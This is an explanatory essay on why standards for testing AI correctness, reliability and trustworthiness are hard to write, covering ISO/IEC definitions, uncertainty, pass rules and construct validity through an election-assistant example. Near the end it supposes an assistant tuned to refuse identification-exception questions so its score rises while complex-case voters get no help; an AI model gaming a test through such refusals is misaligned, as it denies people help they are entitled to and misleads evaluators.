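# Why standards for AI evaluation are hard to write: correctness, reliability and trustworthiness as measurable properties

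## What a standard has to specify, and the three properties in question

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets terms, test methods, requirements or procedures for others to follow. It lets strangers rely on the same claim. Someone buying a one-metre steel rod does not need to visit the factory, because buyer and maker accept the same definition of length and the same way of checking it. Standards bodies are now trying to write comparable documents for artificial intelligence (AI), and the properties they most want to specify include correctness, reliability and trustworthiness. Correctness is whether an output is right by a stated criterion. Reliability is, roughly, whether a system keeps performing as it should. Trustworthiness, the broadest of the three, is whether a system meets the expectations of the people who depend on it, in a way they can check.

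All three properties are hardest to test in generative models, which are AI models that produce new content, such as text, images or computer code, in response to an input. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, builds text one small piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

Suppose an election office wants to put an assistant of this kind on its website to answer the public's questions about how to register, what identification to bring, when the polls close and whether a postal ballot will arrive in time. The office wants to buy one that meets a standard. What would the standard have to specify?

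### Four kinds of standard

Some standards only define terms. No one can pass or fail them, but every other kind of standard uses their definitions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a basic AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. ISO/IEC (2022) define an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content, forecasts or decisions, for objectives that humans have set. The 2022 text had no entry for generative AI, but a draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), adds one, along with entries for large language models and prompts.

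A test-method standard describes how to obtain a result. The nearest AI example is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), which covers systems that sort inputs into classes, as a spam filter does. Testers using it still have to choose how to measure performance, since it lists about a dozen measures and curves, including accuracy, for two-class sorting alone. The voting assistant writes sentences rather than choosing from a list of classes, so a method for scoring a spam filter is of little use for evaluating it.

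Product requirements add an acceptance threshold, the value that a measured result must reach. A standard for machine parts might require a one-metre rod to be within 0.1 millimetres of its stated length. The clearest example in AI is still a proposal, sketched in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), for a standard covering software that helps clinicians sort patients by urgency. It would set minimum values for sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

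Management-system standards cover how an organisation is run, not how well its product performs. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps a company set up a system for managing its AI work. A supplier could run such a system conscientiously and still sell an assistant that gives the wrong closing time for the polls, because clauses about responsibilities and record-keeping do not measure the assistant's answers.

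In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The election office would find a certificate useful if it covered the assistant itself, which requires both a test method and a threshold. A threshold such as "at least 95% correct" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to calculate the percentage.

### What a test method has to fix

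The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes testing from evaluation, which is looser and can include interviews or expert judgement. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard defines testing as the strictly specified determination of measurable characteristics by a repeatable procedure. To be that strict, a method and the requirement attached to it have to specify the object under test, the measurand (the exact quantity to be measured), the procedure, the uncertainty and the pass rule.

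For the steel rod, the object being tested is the piece of metal on the bench. The voting assistant is harder to identify because it consists of a model, the instructions the election office wrote for it, the documents it looks up, and settings such as the one that controls how random its wording is. Changing any of these makes a different object, and suppliers update models often. According to Bisconti and Galisai, a standard for AI must define which changes invalidate an earlier test result.

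Specifying the measurand takes care, even for a steel rod. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, whose vocabulary is the common reference for measurement science, gives the example of a rod in a room at 23 °C when the specification calls for its length at 20 °C, which is the measurand (JCGM, 2012). A one-metre rod is about 0.035 millimetres longer in the warmer room, so the laboratory has to correct its reading. In the committee's other example, the wrong kind of voltmeter draws enough current from a battery to lower the voltage being measured, and again the laboratory must correct for it. Similarly, a tester who tells the assistant to reply only "yes" or "no", to make the marking easier, may get different answers from those a voter would get.

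For the assistant, a first attempt at a measurand might be "the share of questions about voting that it answers correctly". This doesn't specify which questions to include, whether common questions count more than rare ones, or what "correctly" means. For example, an answer that gives the right registration deadline but omits an exception for people who have just moved house is true for most voters but would mislead a few.

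JCGM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the measurand. It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 870 are plainly right, 70 are plainly wrong and 60 are true but incomplete. A laboratory that counts the incomplete answers as wrong reports 87%, and one that counts them as right reports 93%. If the threshold is 90%, the assistant fails at the first laboratory and passes at the second, though neither has made a mistake. Only a fuller definition would remove this difference, however many questions the laboratories add.

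A measurement procedure describes a measurement, including any calculation, in enough detail for another operator to carry it out. For the rod, it covers how to support the metal, how long to let it settle to room temperature, which gauge to use, how many readings to take and how to correct them. For the assistant, much of the procedure is tedious, but a standard could simply stipulate it: the wording of each question, whether each one starts a fresh conversation, how many times to ask it, and whether a refusal counts as an error. The main gap is the marking rule, because the rod's gauge gives a number, whereas a person or another program has to read the assistant's answer and decide how to mark it.

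The existing vocabulary of metrology mostly concerns quantities, which are properties with a size. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote in April, adds a chapter on nominal properties, which can be sorted into kinds but have no order. Determining a nominal property is called an "examination", and it has its own procedure and uncertainty. Marking answers as right or wrong looks much more like an examination than like measuring a quantity. The percentage calculated from those marks carries the uncertainty in each one.

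Uncertainty describes the spread of values that one could reasonably assign to the measurand. A laboratory estimates part of it from repeated readings of the rod and part from other information, such as the gauge's certificate. For the assistant, the uncertainty from using a sample of questions is easy to estimate. With 1,000 independent questions and a score near 90%, it is about two percentage points either way, and with 10,000 it falls to about 0.6. Variation between the assistant's runs and disagreement between markers add to this, and combining these contributions is routine. The six-point gap between the strict and the lenient laboratory is harder to handle, because it is much larger than the sampling error and formulas based on sample size do not account for it.

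A standard also has to specify a pass rule. If a rod measures 1,000.09 millimetres, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and the upper limit is 1,000.10, it may be within the limit or just outside it. The rule has to settle whether the maker or the buyer bears the risk of a wrong decision. A standard for the assistant needs the same kind of rule, but it also has to set the limit. The rod's tolerance comes from the machine it has to fit, whereas the election office has no comparable basis for deciding whether 90% or 99% is enough. The assistant's errors also differ in seriousness, since a wrong election date can make someone miss the vote, while a wrong room number delays them by a few minutes.

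Two further terms describe whether the method works. Repeatability is how close results are when the same laboratory measures the same or similar objects again within a short time, with the same procedure, operators, equipment and conditions. Reproducibility is how close results are when the place, operators and equipment differ. A gauge that reads 0.05 millimetres too long every time has excellent repeatability, and only a comparison with another laboratory's gauge will reveal the error. A buyer needs reproducibility because they have to trust a result from another laboratory.

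A laboratory could easily check the voting assistant's repeatability by asking it the same 1,000 questions twice in one afternoon and comparing the two scores. If a second laboratory runs the test a month later, the supplier may have updated the model, and the two laboratories would then be measuring different systems. Fixing the software versions and the source of randomness helps, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that such controlled conditions often differ from real use, where load varies and updates arrive. They would require the measured properties to stay stable under controlled variation, rather than require identical outputs. This seems the right target for text that varies in harmless ways, but a standard would still need a figure for how much variation is acceptable.

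### What the ISO/IEC definitions settle

The official definitions supply only part of the missing detail. Most of them are in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general. It does not list correctness among its characteristics of trustworthiness. The closest is accuracy, which it defines as a measure of how close results are to "the true values or the values accepted as being true".

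The definition of accuracy comes from a standard on location referencing for digital maps, where closeness is a distance and a position can be four metres out. It is harder to apply to text, because an election date is either right or wrong, and a three-sentence answer can be right in only two of its sentences. Anyone who uses the definition for text therefore has to decide who determines which answers are accepted as true, and what closeness means for prose. AI researchers generally avoid the second question by defining accuracy as the share of outputs marked correct on a stated set of tasks. In metrology, the JCGM holds that accuracy is not a quantity and has no numerical value, although one measurement can be more accurate than another.

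The *Trustworthiness* vocabulary gives two definitions of reliability. The cybersecurity definition is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The engineering definition is an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure" over a stated period and in stated conditions, which is much closer to being testable. According to its notes, the period may be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, and the unit should always be clear. The user has to supply the requirement, the period and the conditions. For the voting assistant, these might be no wrong deadline in 10,000 conversations, in English and Spanish, during the last month before an election. The cybersecurity definition includes no period or conditions, and does not specify whose intention counts.

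Official documents on AI use both definitions. ISO/IEC 22989 has the cybersecurity wording, according to the transcription in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from the committee responsible for the standard. NIST's framework for managing AI risk has the engineering wording, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. A supplier and a buyer could therefore both cite an official definition of reliability and mean different things.

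Both definitions concern the system. A measurement can also be reliable, to the degree that repeating it gives the same result. NIST lists this separately, as the reliability of an approach to testing. A test can be reliable even when the system it measures is not. An assistant that gets a third of its answers wrong is an unreliable source of voting advice, but if every laboratory finds the same third, the test is highly reliable. A sound assistant can also get erratic scores because the markers disagree.

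ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It based this wording on what contributions from many groups had in common, which may explain why the definition is so broad. The committee's vocabulary lists fifteen characteristics of trustworthiness, including accuracy, reliability, privacy and usability. The corresponding note in ISO/IEC 22989 lists twelve but omits accuracy. Both lists are only examples, and the characteristics that apply depend on the context.

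This definition leaves its user to decide who the stakeholders are, what they expect and which expectation takes priority when two conflict. For example, a voter may want a straight answer about a disputed identification rule, while the election office's lawyers may prefer the assistant to refer every such question to a member of staff. The firmest word in the definition is "verifiable", which ISO/IEC explain as including measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. Saying that people like the assistant, without evidence, would therefore not be enough.

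"Calibration" causes a different confusion, because it has two established meanings. In a measurement laboratory, it means comparing an instrument's readings with known reference values and using the comparison to turn later readings into results. In the study of AI, it usually means agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If the assistant attaches "90% sure" to a hundred answers and about ninety of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. There are several formulas for scoring this. An instrument technician and a machine-learning engineer could therefore both report that they had checked calibration without having checked any of the same things. The calibration row is empty in the SC 42 working page's table of twenty published and planned standards.

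### Who writes the standards, and why the wording matters

SC 42 is the subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1 that writes international AI standards for use across industries. Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, which vote on the final text. NIST, which does not issue international standards, contributes preliminary drafts to the American committee that takes part in SC 42, and after that it has no more say than any other contributor.

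These documents are voluntary, but in the European Union some of them acquire a kind of legal force. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, mostly without technical detail. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to supply that detail through standards in ten areas, including accuracy, and the work is still under way. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

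In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A provider can therefore ignore a "should" and still comply. A "shall" does little more if the terms attached to it are vague. If a clause says the provider "shall measure accuracy" without defining the quantity to be measured, each provider can choose the version that makes its product look best. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the law, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague match weakens the presumption of conformity and invites litigation.

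Under the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, a robust system is one that can keep performing equally well in "any circumstances". The *Trustworthiness* vocabulary adopted this definition but changed "any" to "a variety of". No laboratory could ever show that a system meets the original definition, but almost any laboratory could claim to have shown that a system meets the revised one.

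## The case for testing outputs against a numerical limit

One remedy for wording as loose as "a variety of" circumstances is to require a number. On this view, a standard should state the task, how to sample cases fairly, how to mark answers, how to report uncertainty and what limit the result must meet. For the election office's assistant, the tester might pick 1,000 questions at random from last year's enquiries and require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers to be at least 93%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over repeated tests, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value.

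A test like this assesses the product, whereas a management-system certificate covers the supplier. The tester doesn't need to understand how the model works inside, and a rival laboratory can repeat the test and contradict the first result. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argues that developers of generative models have to keep measuring outputs because a language model's answers vary, whereas engineers can approve a bridge from its plans because it doesn't change from one car to the next. MLCommons proposes that bodies such as ISO set broad objectives and that benchmark organisations turn them into precise metrics, which they can revise quickly. It cites the safety testing of new cars as a precedent, and credits that testing with raising the market share of five-star cars from almost nothing to more than 86% in one large market over several decades.

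Some of the tools for such testing already exist. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that offers common data, metrics and scoring for AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers cannot see the test sets, so a model is less likely to score well because the questions were in its training data.

### What ISO/IEC 25059 and TS 4213 specify

The international standard closest to this view is ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems. A quality model is an organised list of characteristics that buyers and developers can use to check their requirements for gaps. One of these characteristics is functional correctness, which ISO/IEC (2023) define as how far a product gives correct results with "the needed degree of precision".

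The definition comes from an older standard for ordinary software. For AI, ISO/IEC added a note that systems do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances. A payroll program that gets one payslip in fifty wrong has a bug, but an image classifier with the same error rate may be working as well as its makers hoped. Since some errors are normal, ISO/IEC call for measuring both correctness and incorrectness carefully, and cite TS 4213 for example measures.

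The definition still leaves open which results are correct and how much precision is "needed". *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company has to add its own metrics and thresholds before it can apply the standard. The next edition is unlikely to change this, because the draft text in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* keeps the same definition of functional correctness. It does add a model for the quality of AI services and a characteristic for environmental sustainability. Voting on a draft closed in March 2026, and ISO lists the edition as still under development.

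TS 4213, which covers classifiers such as spam filters, gives more detail on procedure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TS 4213 : 2022* (2023), an identical national edition, sets out five steps, which are to determine the task, specify the metrics, conduct the evaluation, collect and analyse the outputs, and generate the results. It requires that test data not overlap with training data, that all models in a comparison be tested on the same data, and that the hardware and system software stay the same throughout. It also recommends that testers report how they established the right label for each item and how reliable those labels are.

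An annex to TS 4213 gives the example of a classifier that sorts 4,964 items into three classes and gets 4,265 of them right, or 85.9%. It finds 92% of the items in class A and 88% of those in class B, but only 29% of those in class C, by far the smallest class. The unweighted average of those three rates is 69.7%. If a contract required "at least 80%", the same outputs would pass on overall accuracy and fail on the class average. TS 4213 explains when each kind of average is suitable and requires testers to report why they chose one, but it sets no pass limit.

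Leaving these choices to the user is sensible because the right metric and limit depend on the job. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, gives the example of weather satellite software, which needs to be more reliable than banking software. Trenta argues that an organisation can always measure its own product and rate it against its own target, but that comparing products is hard because even those that perform the same task differ in their models, training data and operating conditions. The drawback is that a buyer may be unable to compare figures from two suppliers who both follow the standard.

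ISO and IEC are turning TS 4213 into a full international standard. The German standards body DIN dates the draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026), to July 2026. According to ISO, it covers regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation as well as classification. The scope does not list text generation, so the election office would still have no official method for scoring its assistant.

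### Turning a percentage into a verdict

Albertini and colleagues propose a four-step method to fill the gap in ISO/IEC 25059. First, the people who depend on the system agree on a metric and a limit, such as catching at least 95% of fraudulent payments. Next, testers and a specialist in the field divide the cases into groups that might affect performance, such as regions or types of transaction. They find out each group's real share and pick cases at random within each group.

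The third step is bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by reusing the test results. A computer draws a sample of the same size from the results, putting each one back after drawing it, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score and repeats the process 1,000 times. The spread of those scores gives a 95% confidence interval.

The last step combines the limit and the interval in a capability index. For a metric with a minimum, the formula is:

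index = (mean score − limit) ÷ (mean score − lower end of the interval)

For a metric with a maximum, such as a false-alarm rate, the formula is the mirror image, and where both limits apply, the smaller index is used. Albertini and colleagues call an index below 1 unacceptable and one above 2 excellent, with 1 as the minimum. For a metric with a minimum, the index is above 1 exactly when the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so requiring an index above 1 is the same rule as the one for the voting assistant.

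The method was tested on two commercial systems. The first estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from images. A specialist worked out an acceptable range for each image by hand, and the company wanted at least 70% of the estimates to fall within range. Of the 42 estimates, 35 did, or 83%, with an interval from 71.4% to 92.9%. The index was 1.12, and the conclusion was that the company could consider deploying the system with continuous monitoring.

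The second system detects credit card fraud, and its limit was to catch at least 98% of actual frauds. It caught 8,951 out of 9,033, or 99.1%. With a reported interval from 98.55% to 99.67%, its index was 1.98, close to "excellent".

The cargo-deck verdict depends on which formula produced the interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew. The usual textbook formula and the bootstrap both gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that works better with small samples. For 35 out of 42, the Wilson interval runs from 69.4% to 91.7%. Its lower end is below the 70% limit, so the index falls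 to 0.96 and the software fails.

A one-sided version of the Wilson formula, which puts all the 5% risk at the lower end, gives a bound of 71.9%, and the software passes again. None of these calculations is wrong, so a standard would have to specify one of them. Bootstrapping also fails when a system makes no errors. If the system gets ten cases out of ten right, every resample is perfect too, so the interval has zero width and the index is infinite. The Wilson interval for the same result starts at 72%.

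The fraud case raises different doubts, about the reported interval and the metric itself. With 9,033 frauds, a simple calculation gives an interval of about 0.2 percentage points either way and an index of about 5.6. The reported interval is nearly three times as wide, about what 1,100 frauds would give, and the paper does not explain the difference. The metric also leaves out false alarms. The system flagged 10,365 legitimate transactions, so more than half of its 19,316 alerts were wrong. That may be acceptable among 109 million transactions, but passing this limit doesn't show whether it is. Plain accuracy would have been an even worse metric, because a program that never flagged anything would have scored 99.99%.

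Both systems are in use, but the paper reports no later results showing whether they stayed above their limits. Albertini and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, who all found the method useful. Two of them worked on the two systems, and all four had just heard the researchers present the method. The interviews are better evidence that practitioners would accept the method than that it separates good systems from bad ones.

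A further problem is that the index depends on the number of questions in the test, even when the score doesn't change. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a system scores 0.78 with a margin of 0.06, so the lower end of its interval is 0.72. The index is 0.08 ÷ 0.06, or 1.33. That margin implies a test of about 183 questions. If the tester uses four times as many and the score stays the same, the margin halves, the lower end rises to 0.75 and the index doubles to 2.67. With only 100 questions, the same score would fail.

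| Questions | Score | Lower end of interval | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.699 | 0.99 | Unacceptable |
| 183 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.33 | Above the minimum |
| 732 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 2.67 | Excellent |

The system is the same in all three rows, but the index grows with the square root of the number of questions, so it partly measures the size of the test. A supplier whose product is only just good enough could raise its rating from "above the minimum" to "excellent" by paying for more testing.

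Cpk, the factory measure on which Albertini and colleagues based their index, doesn't depend on sample size in this way. Its denominator uses the standard deviation of the manufactured parts, and measuring more steel rods gives a better estimate of how much they vary without making them vary less. Albertini and colleagues interpret the cargo-deck index as a sign of the model's instability, but any system that got 35 of 42 cases right would have much the same interval, because the spread of right-or-wrong marks depends only on their average. The index is useful for measuring how strong the evidence is that a system clears its limit. To use it as a grade of quality, a standard would have to fix the number of questions, and even then reporting the score and the interval separately would be clearer.

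### Which accuracy the margin describes

Suppose the voting assistant answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, or 90%. The usual standard error for a proportion p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.021 here. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.2 percentage points, so the laboratory reports 90%, plus or minus 4. The Wilson interval is similar, from 85.1% to 93.4%. But the laboratory knows exactly how many of the 200 answers were right, so it isn't obvious what the margin refers to.

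*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. The four-point margin applies to generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the simple formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but ones that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

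Chance affects a score through which questions end up in the test and which answers the model happens to give. Only the variation in the answers matters for benchmark accuracy. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers the use of language models to sort research abstracts for literature reviews, notes that sampling error is meaningless when a tester has results for every abstract in a review, because those abstracts are the whole population. Any interval the tester reports must then refer to some wider group, which the report should name.

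Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula that separates the two sources of chance. The variance of the score is the variance between questions plus the average variance within a question, all divided by the number of questions. If the assistant always gets 160 of the 200 questions right and gets the other 40 right half the time, its expected score is 90%. The variance between questions is 0.04 and the average variance within a question is 0.05. Together they give the margin of 4.2 points for generalized accuracy, while the within-question variance alone gives 3.1 points for benchmark accuracy.

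If the laboratory asks every question ten times and averages the results, the margin for benchmark accuracy falls to 1.0 point, but the margin for generalized accuracy falls only to 2.9 points. More repetition cannot bring the generalized margin below 2.8, because the laboratory would still have only 200 questions. A supplier could accurately advertise the one-point margin for the benchmark, but the election office needs the wider margin because its voters will ask other questions.

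NIST researchers tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A supplier could therefore show that its model beat a rival on the test without good evidence that it would do so on similar questions.

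Keller and colleagues also estimated generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which has terms for the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a closely related approach, in which ability and difficulty share one scale. In the simplest version, if p is the chance of a right answer:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

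A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed terms with random ones. It treats the difficulties of the test questions as random draws from a wider population, and averaging the chance of a right answer over that population gives the generalized accuracy.

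Across the 22 models, this method produced much the same accuracy estimates as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. It needs more assumptions about the data, although testers can check some of them. It also reveals differences in question difficulty that a single percentage does not. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A laboratory that wanted two equally hard versions of the voting test could not safely rely on election staff to judge which questions were hard.

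Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. An average score alone cannot show whether a system has fixed gaps in its knowledge or changes its answers between runs.

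### What the statistics assume

All of these intervals assume the marks are right. Suppose the voting assistant's true accuracy is 90%, but the markers misjudge 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. The expected score is then 86%. With 10,000 questions, the interval runs from about 85.3% to 86.7%, which excludes the true value. If the limit is 88%, the system fails even though its true accuracy is above the limit. A larger test would not fix this, because it would only narrow the interval around 86%.

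In the cargo-deck and fraud cases, the testers had a specialist's range for each image and a record of which payments were fraudulent. Generated text often has no such reference, which is a form of what software engineers call the test oracle problem, and an answer key can contain mistakes. Statistical corrections can help when another language model marks the text. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free software package that includes them. Such corrections use a smaller set of human marks to estimate the error in the model's marks, so they still depend on the human marks being right.

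The intervals also assume that the test is a fair sample from a known population of questions. Miller acknowledges that this population is "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". An election office has a record of last year's enquiries, which is more than most testers have, but the mix of questions can change. Suppose that the assistant gets 95% of routine questions right and 60% of questions about exceptions to the identification rules. If one question in ten is about exceptions, its accuracy is 91.5%. If the rules change and the share rises to four in ten, its accuracy falls to 81%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

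The cargo-deck test has this weakness, because specialists judged the 42 images to be typical but the paper doesn't describe a random draw. The software's errors came in images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck, so its true success rate depends on how often those conditions occur. One of the practitioners whom Albertini and colleagues interviewed said that careful sampling won't correct an unrepresentative dataset. Another argued that matching real proportions in a sample may be the wrong goal for fraud, where the rare cases matter most and keep changing.

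Questions can also be related to each other. If the 200 voting questions cover only 50 facts, each in four wordings, and the assistant gets all four wordings of a fact either right or wrong, then the laboratory has 50 independent observations and the margin is 8.3 points rather than 4.2. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. A standard can require testers to report the groups and use the adjusted formula, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the adjustment is unreliable on small tests.

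Albertini and colleagues report that the cargo-deck company required 70% as its limit, but they don't say why it chose that figure. One interviewee doubted that anyone could set a clear threshold for very abstract problems. No amount of data would settle where to set the limit, because that depends on the consequences of an error and on what the alternative is.

Defenders of numerical limits can accept most of this. They reply that people can audit and improve a stated limit, even an imperfect one, but not a judgement that a system is "sufficiently accurate". Albertini and colleagues defend their index partly because it replaces an engineer's "feeling" about a metric with a standard indicator, and MLCommons expects benchmarks to keep changing as AI does. The cargo-deck case supports this reply, though not in the way its authors intended. They published the limit, the count and the method,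 so anyone can recalculate the interval and find that the verdict depends on the formula. Estimates of question difficulty like those in the NIST report can also reveal faulty questions, which the test's owners can then fix.

This is a strong reply for errors in the calculation, the sample or the questions. It can also work for errors in the limit if someone collects the evidence needed to revise the limit. TS 4213 advises testers to consider a baseline, and the staff who answer the election office's telephones are an obvious one. If they get 94% of the same questions right, the office has a reason to reject an assistant that gets 90%. The assistant's score alone would not have given it that reason. But the comparison is valid only if the office marks both by the same rule. If that rule accepts answers that are true but leave out an exception the voter needed, the staff and the assistant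 could both score well while misleading the same people, and recalculating the interval would not reveal the problem.

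## The case for defining the property before measuring it

Researchers in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measuring abilities and attitudes, would question a marking rule like that before calculating any interval. They would be concerned with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A construct is a property, such as intelligence, that nobody can observe directly, so testers infer it from things they can observe. On this view, a precise score for the voting assistant is worthless until the election office knows which property it measures.

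Measuring the wrong thing precisely can do great damage, as a case from American health care shows. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes software that chooses patients for programmes offering extra help to people with complex needs. Nobody can observe future need directly, so many of these models predicted the future cost of each patient's care instead. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with similar needs, and therefore lower past costs. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. More data would have improved the predictions of cost, but the models would still have underestimated Black patients' needs.

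### From a loose idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from political science. The first level, the "background concept", is everything people might mean by a word. The second, the "systematised concept", is an explicit definition chosen from that range. This definition includes indicators, which are variables tied to something observable, and a rule for combining them. The third level is the measurement instruments, which are the marking guides, programs and formulas that give the indicators their values. The fourth is the measurements themselves.

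For the voting assistant, the background concept covers every sense of a "correct" answer. A lawyer may mean that the answer contains no false statement about electoral law. An official may mean that it agrees with the office's published guidance, and a voter may mean that following it leads to a counted vote.

Suppose the office defines an answer as correct if a voter in the circumstances described in the question could act on it and meet every legal requirement in time. It then picks two indicators, the number of false statements that affect what the voter must do and the number of missing conditions that apply to that voter. The answer is correct if both numbers are zero.

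This definition would end the disagreement between the strict and lenient laboratories, which reported 87% and 93% for the same 1,000 answers because only the strict one marked 60 incomplete answers wrong. If 20 of the 60 left out a condition that applied to the person asking, and the other 40 left out one that didn't, both laboratories would report 91%. A stricter definition, under which an answer must be safe for anyone who reads it, would count all 60 as wrong and give 87%. The choice between the two definitions depends on whom the office wants to protect, so it can't be made on statistical grounds.

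Next, the office needs an instrument, starting with people to mark the answers. Election lawyers would be good at spotting missing conditions, while first-time voters would be better at noticing sentences that are easy to misread. The markers need a guide with examples and counterexamples, and the office needs to pilot it to find out where they interpret it differently. Only then can the office mark a sample of answers and calculate a score.

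Wallach and colleagues want to keep the definition separate from the instrument partly so that more people can take part. A disability group could object that a definition ignores voters who need help at the polling station, but it would struggle to spot the same omission in the program that marks the answers. Developers often measure a property without first defining it precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, give a general definition of a stereotype and then rely on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Tests for whether a model reproduces its training data have a similar gap. Someone has to decide whether a copied passage counts at 30 tokens (word pieces) or only at 50, and the decision may matter in a copyright case.

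### Three kinds of validity

A test can be reliable without being valid. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives the example of a program that marks answers to "What is the capital of France?" by searching for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so repeating the test would never expose the fault. Testers need other evidence, which they traditionally divide into content, criterion and construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach note that some disciplines treat content and criterion validity as parts of construct validity. The separate names are still useful for distinguishing kinds of evidence.

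Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the whole property and nothing else. If the office takes its questions from last year's website enquiries, the test leaves out everyone who telephoned instead, and it may have hardly any questions about voting after a prison sentence. If markers deduct points for spelling, the score also reflects spelling, which is irrelevant. People who know the subject have to judge content validity, although researchers can count some gaps. Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to a list of model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. A tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6% of the coverage and performance reliability for 31.2%, while no question tested whether a model could evade human oversight.

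Criterion validity is how well a score corresponds to an outcome outside the test. The office could give volunteers invented circumstances, ask them to follow the assistant's advice, and have officials check whether each volunteer arrived in time with the right documents. If volunteers using assistants that scored 95% on the test fail this check as often as those using assistants that scored 85%, the score has little criterion validity, perhaps because the higher-scoring assistants bury the deadline in a long answer. Outcomes among real voters would be more convincing but harder to interpret, because officials also turn voters away for reasons unrelated to the advice.

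To gather evidence of construct validity in the narrower sense, evaluators check whether scores behave as the definition implies. Scores should agree with the results of another sound method, such as senior officials judging the same conversations without seeing the marks. The office could also swap the assistant's documents for those of the previous election and check that the score drops. Scores should not depend on unrelated properties, which the office could test by rewriting correct answers in clumsy but accurate prose. If the marks fall, the test partly measures style. Some mathematics benchmarks have failed this kind of check. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should have no bearing on its reasoning skill.

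They also treat the consequences of using a measure as evidence about its validity, though many testers would consider those consequences a separate matter. If the voting test penalises wrong answers but not refusals, the supplier may make the assistant refuse every question about identification exceptions. The score would rise, but the voters with the most complicated circumstances would get no help.

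This work does not give a standards committee a pass mark for validity. Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say definitively how much is enough. A standard could still require particular checks, such as the one with rewritten answers, and require the laboratory to publish the results.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

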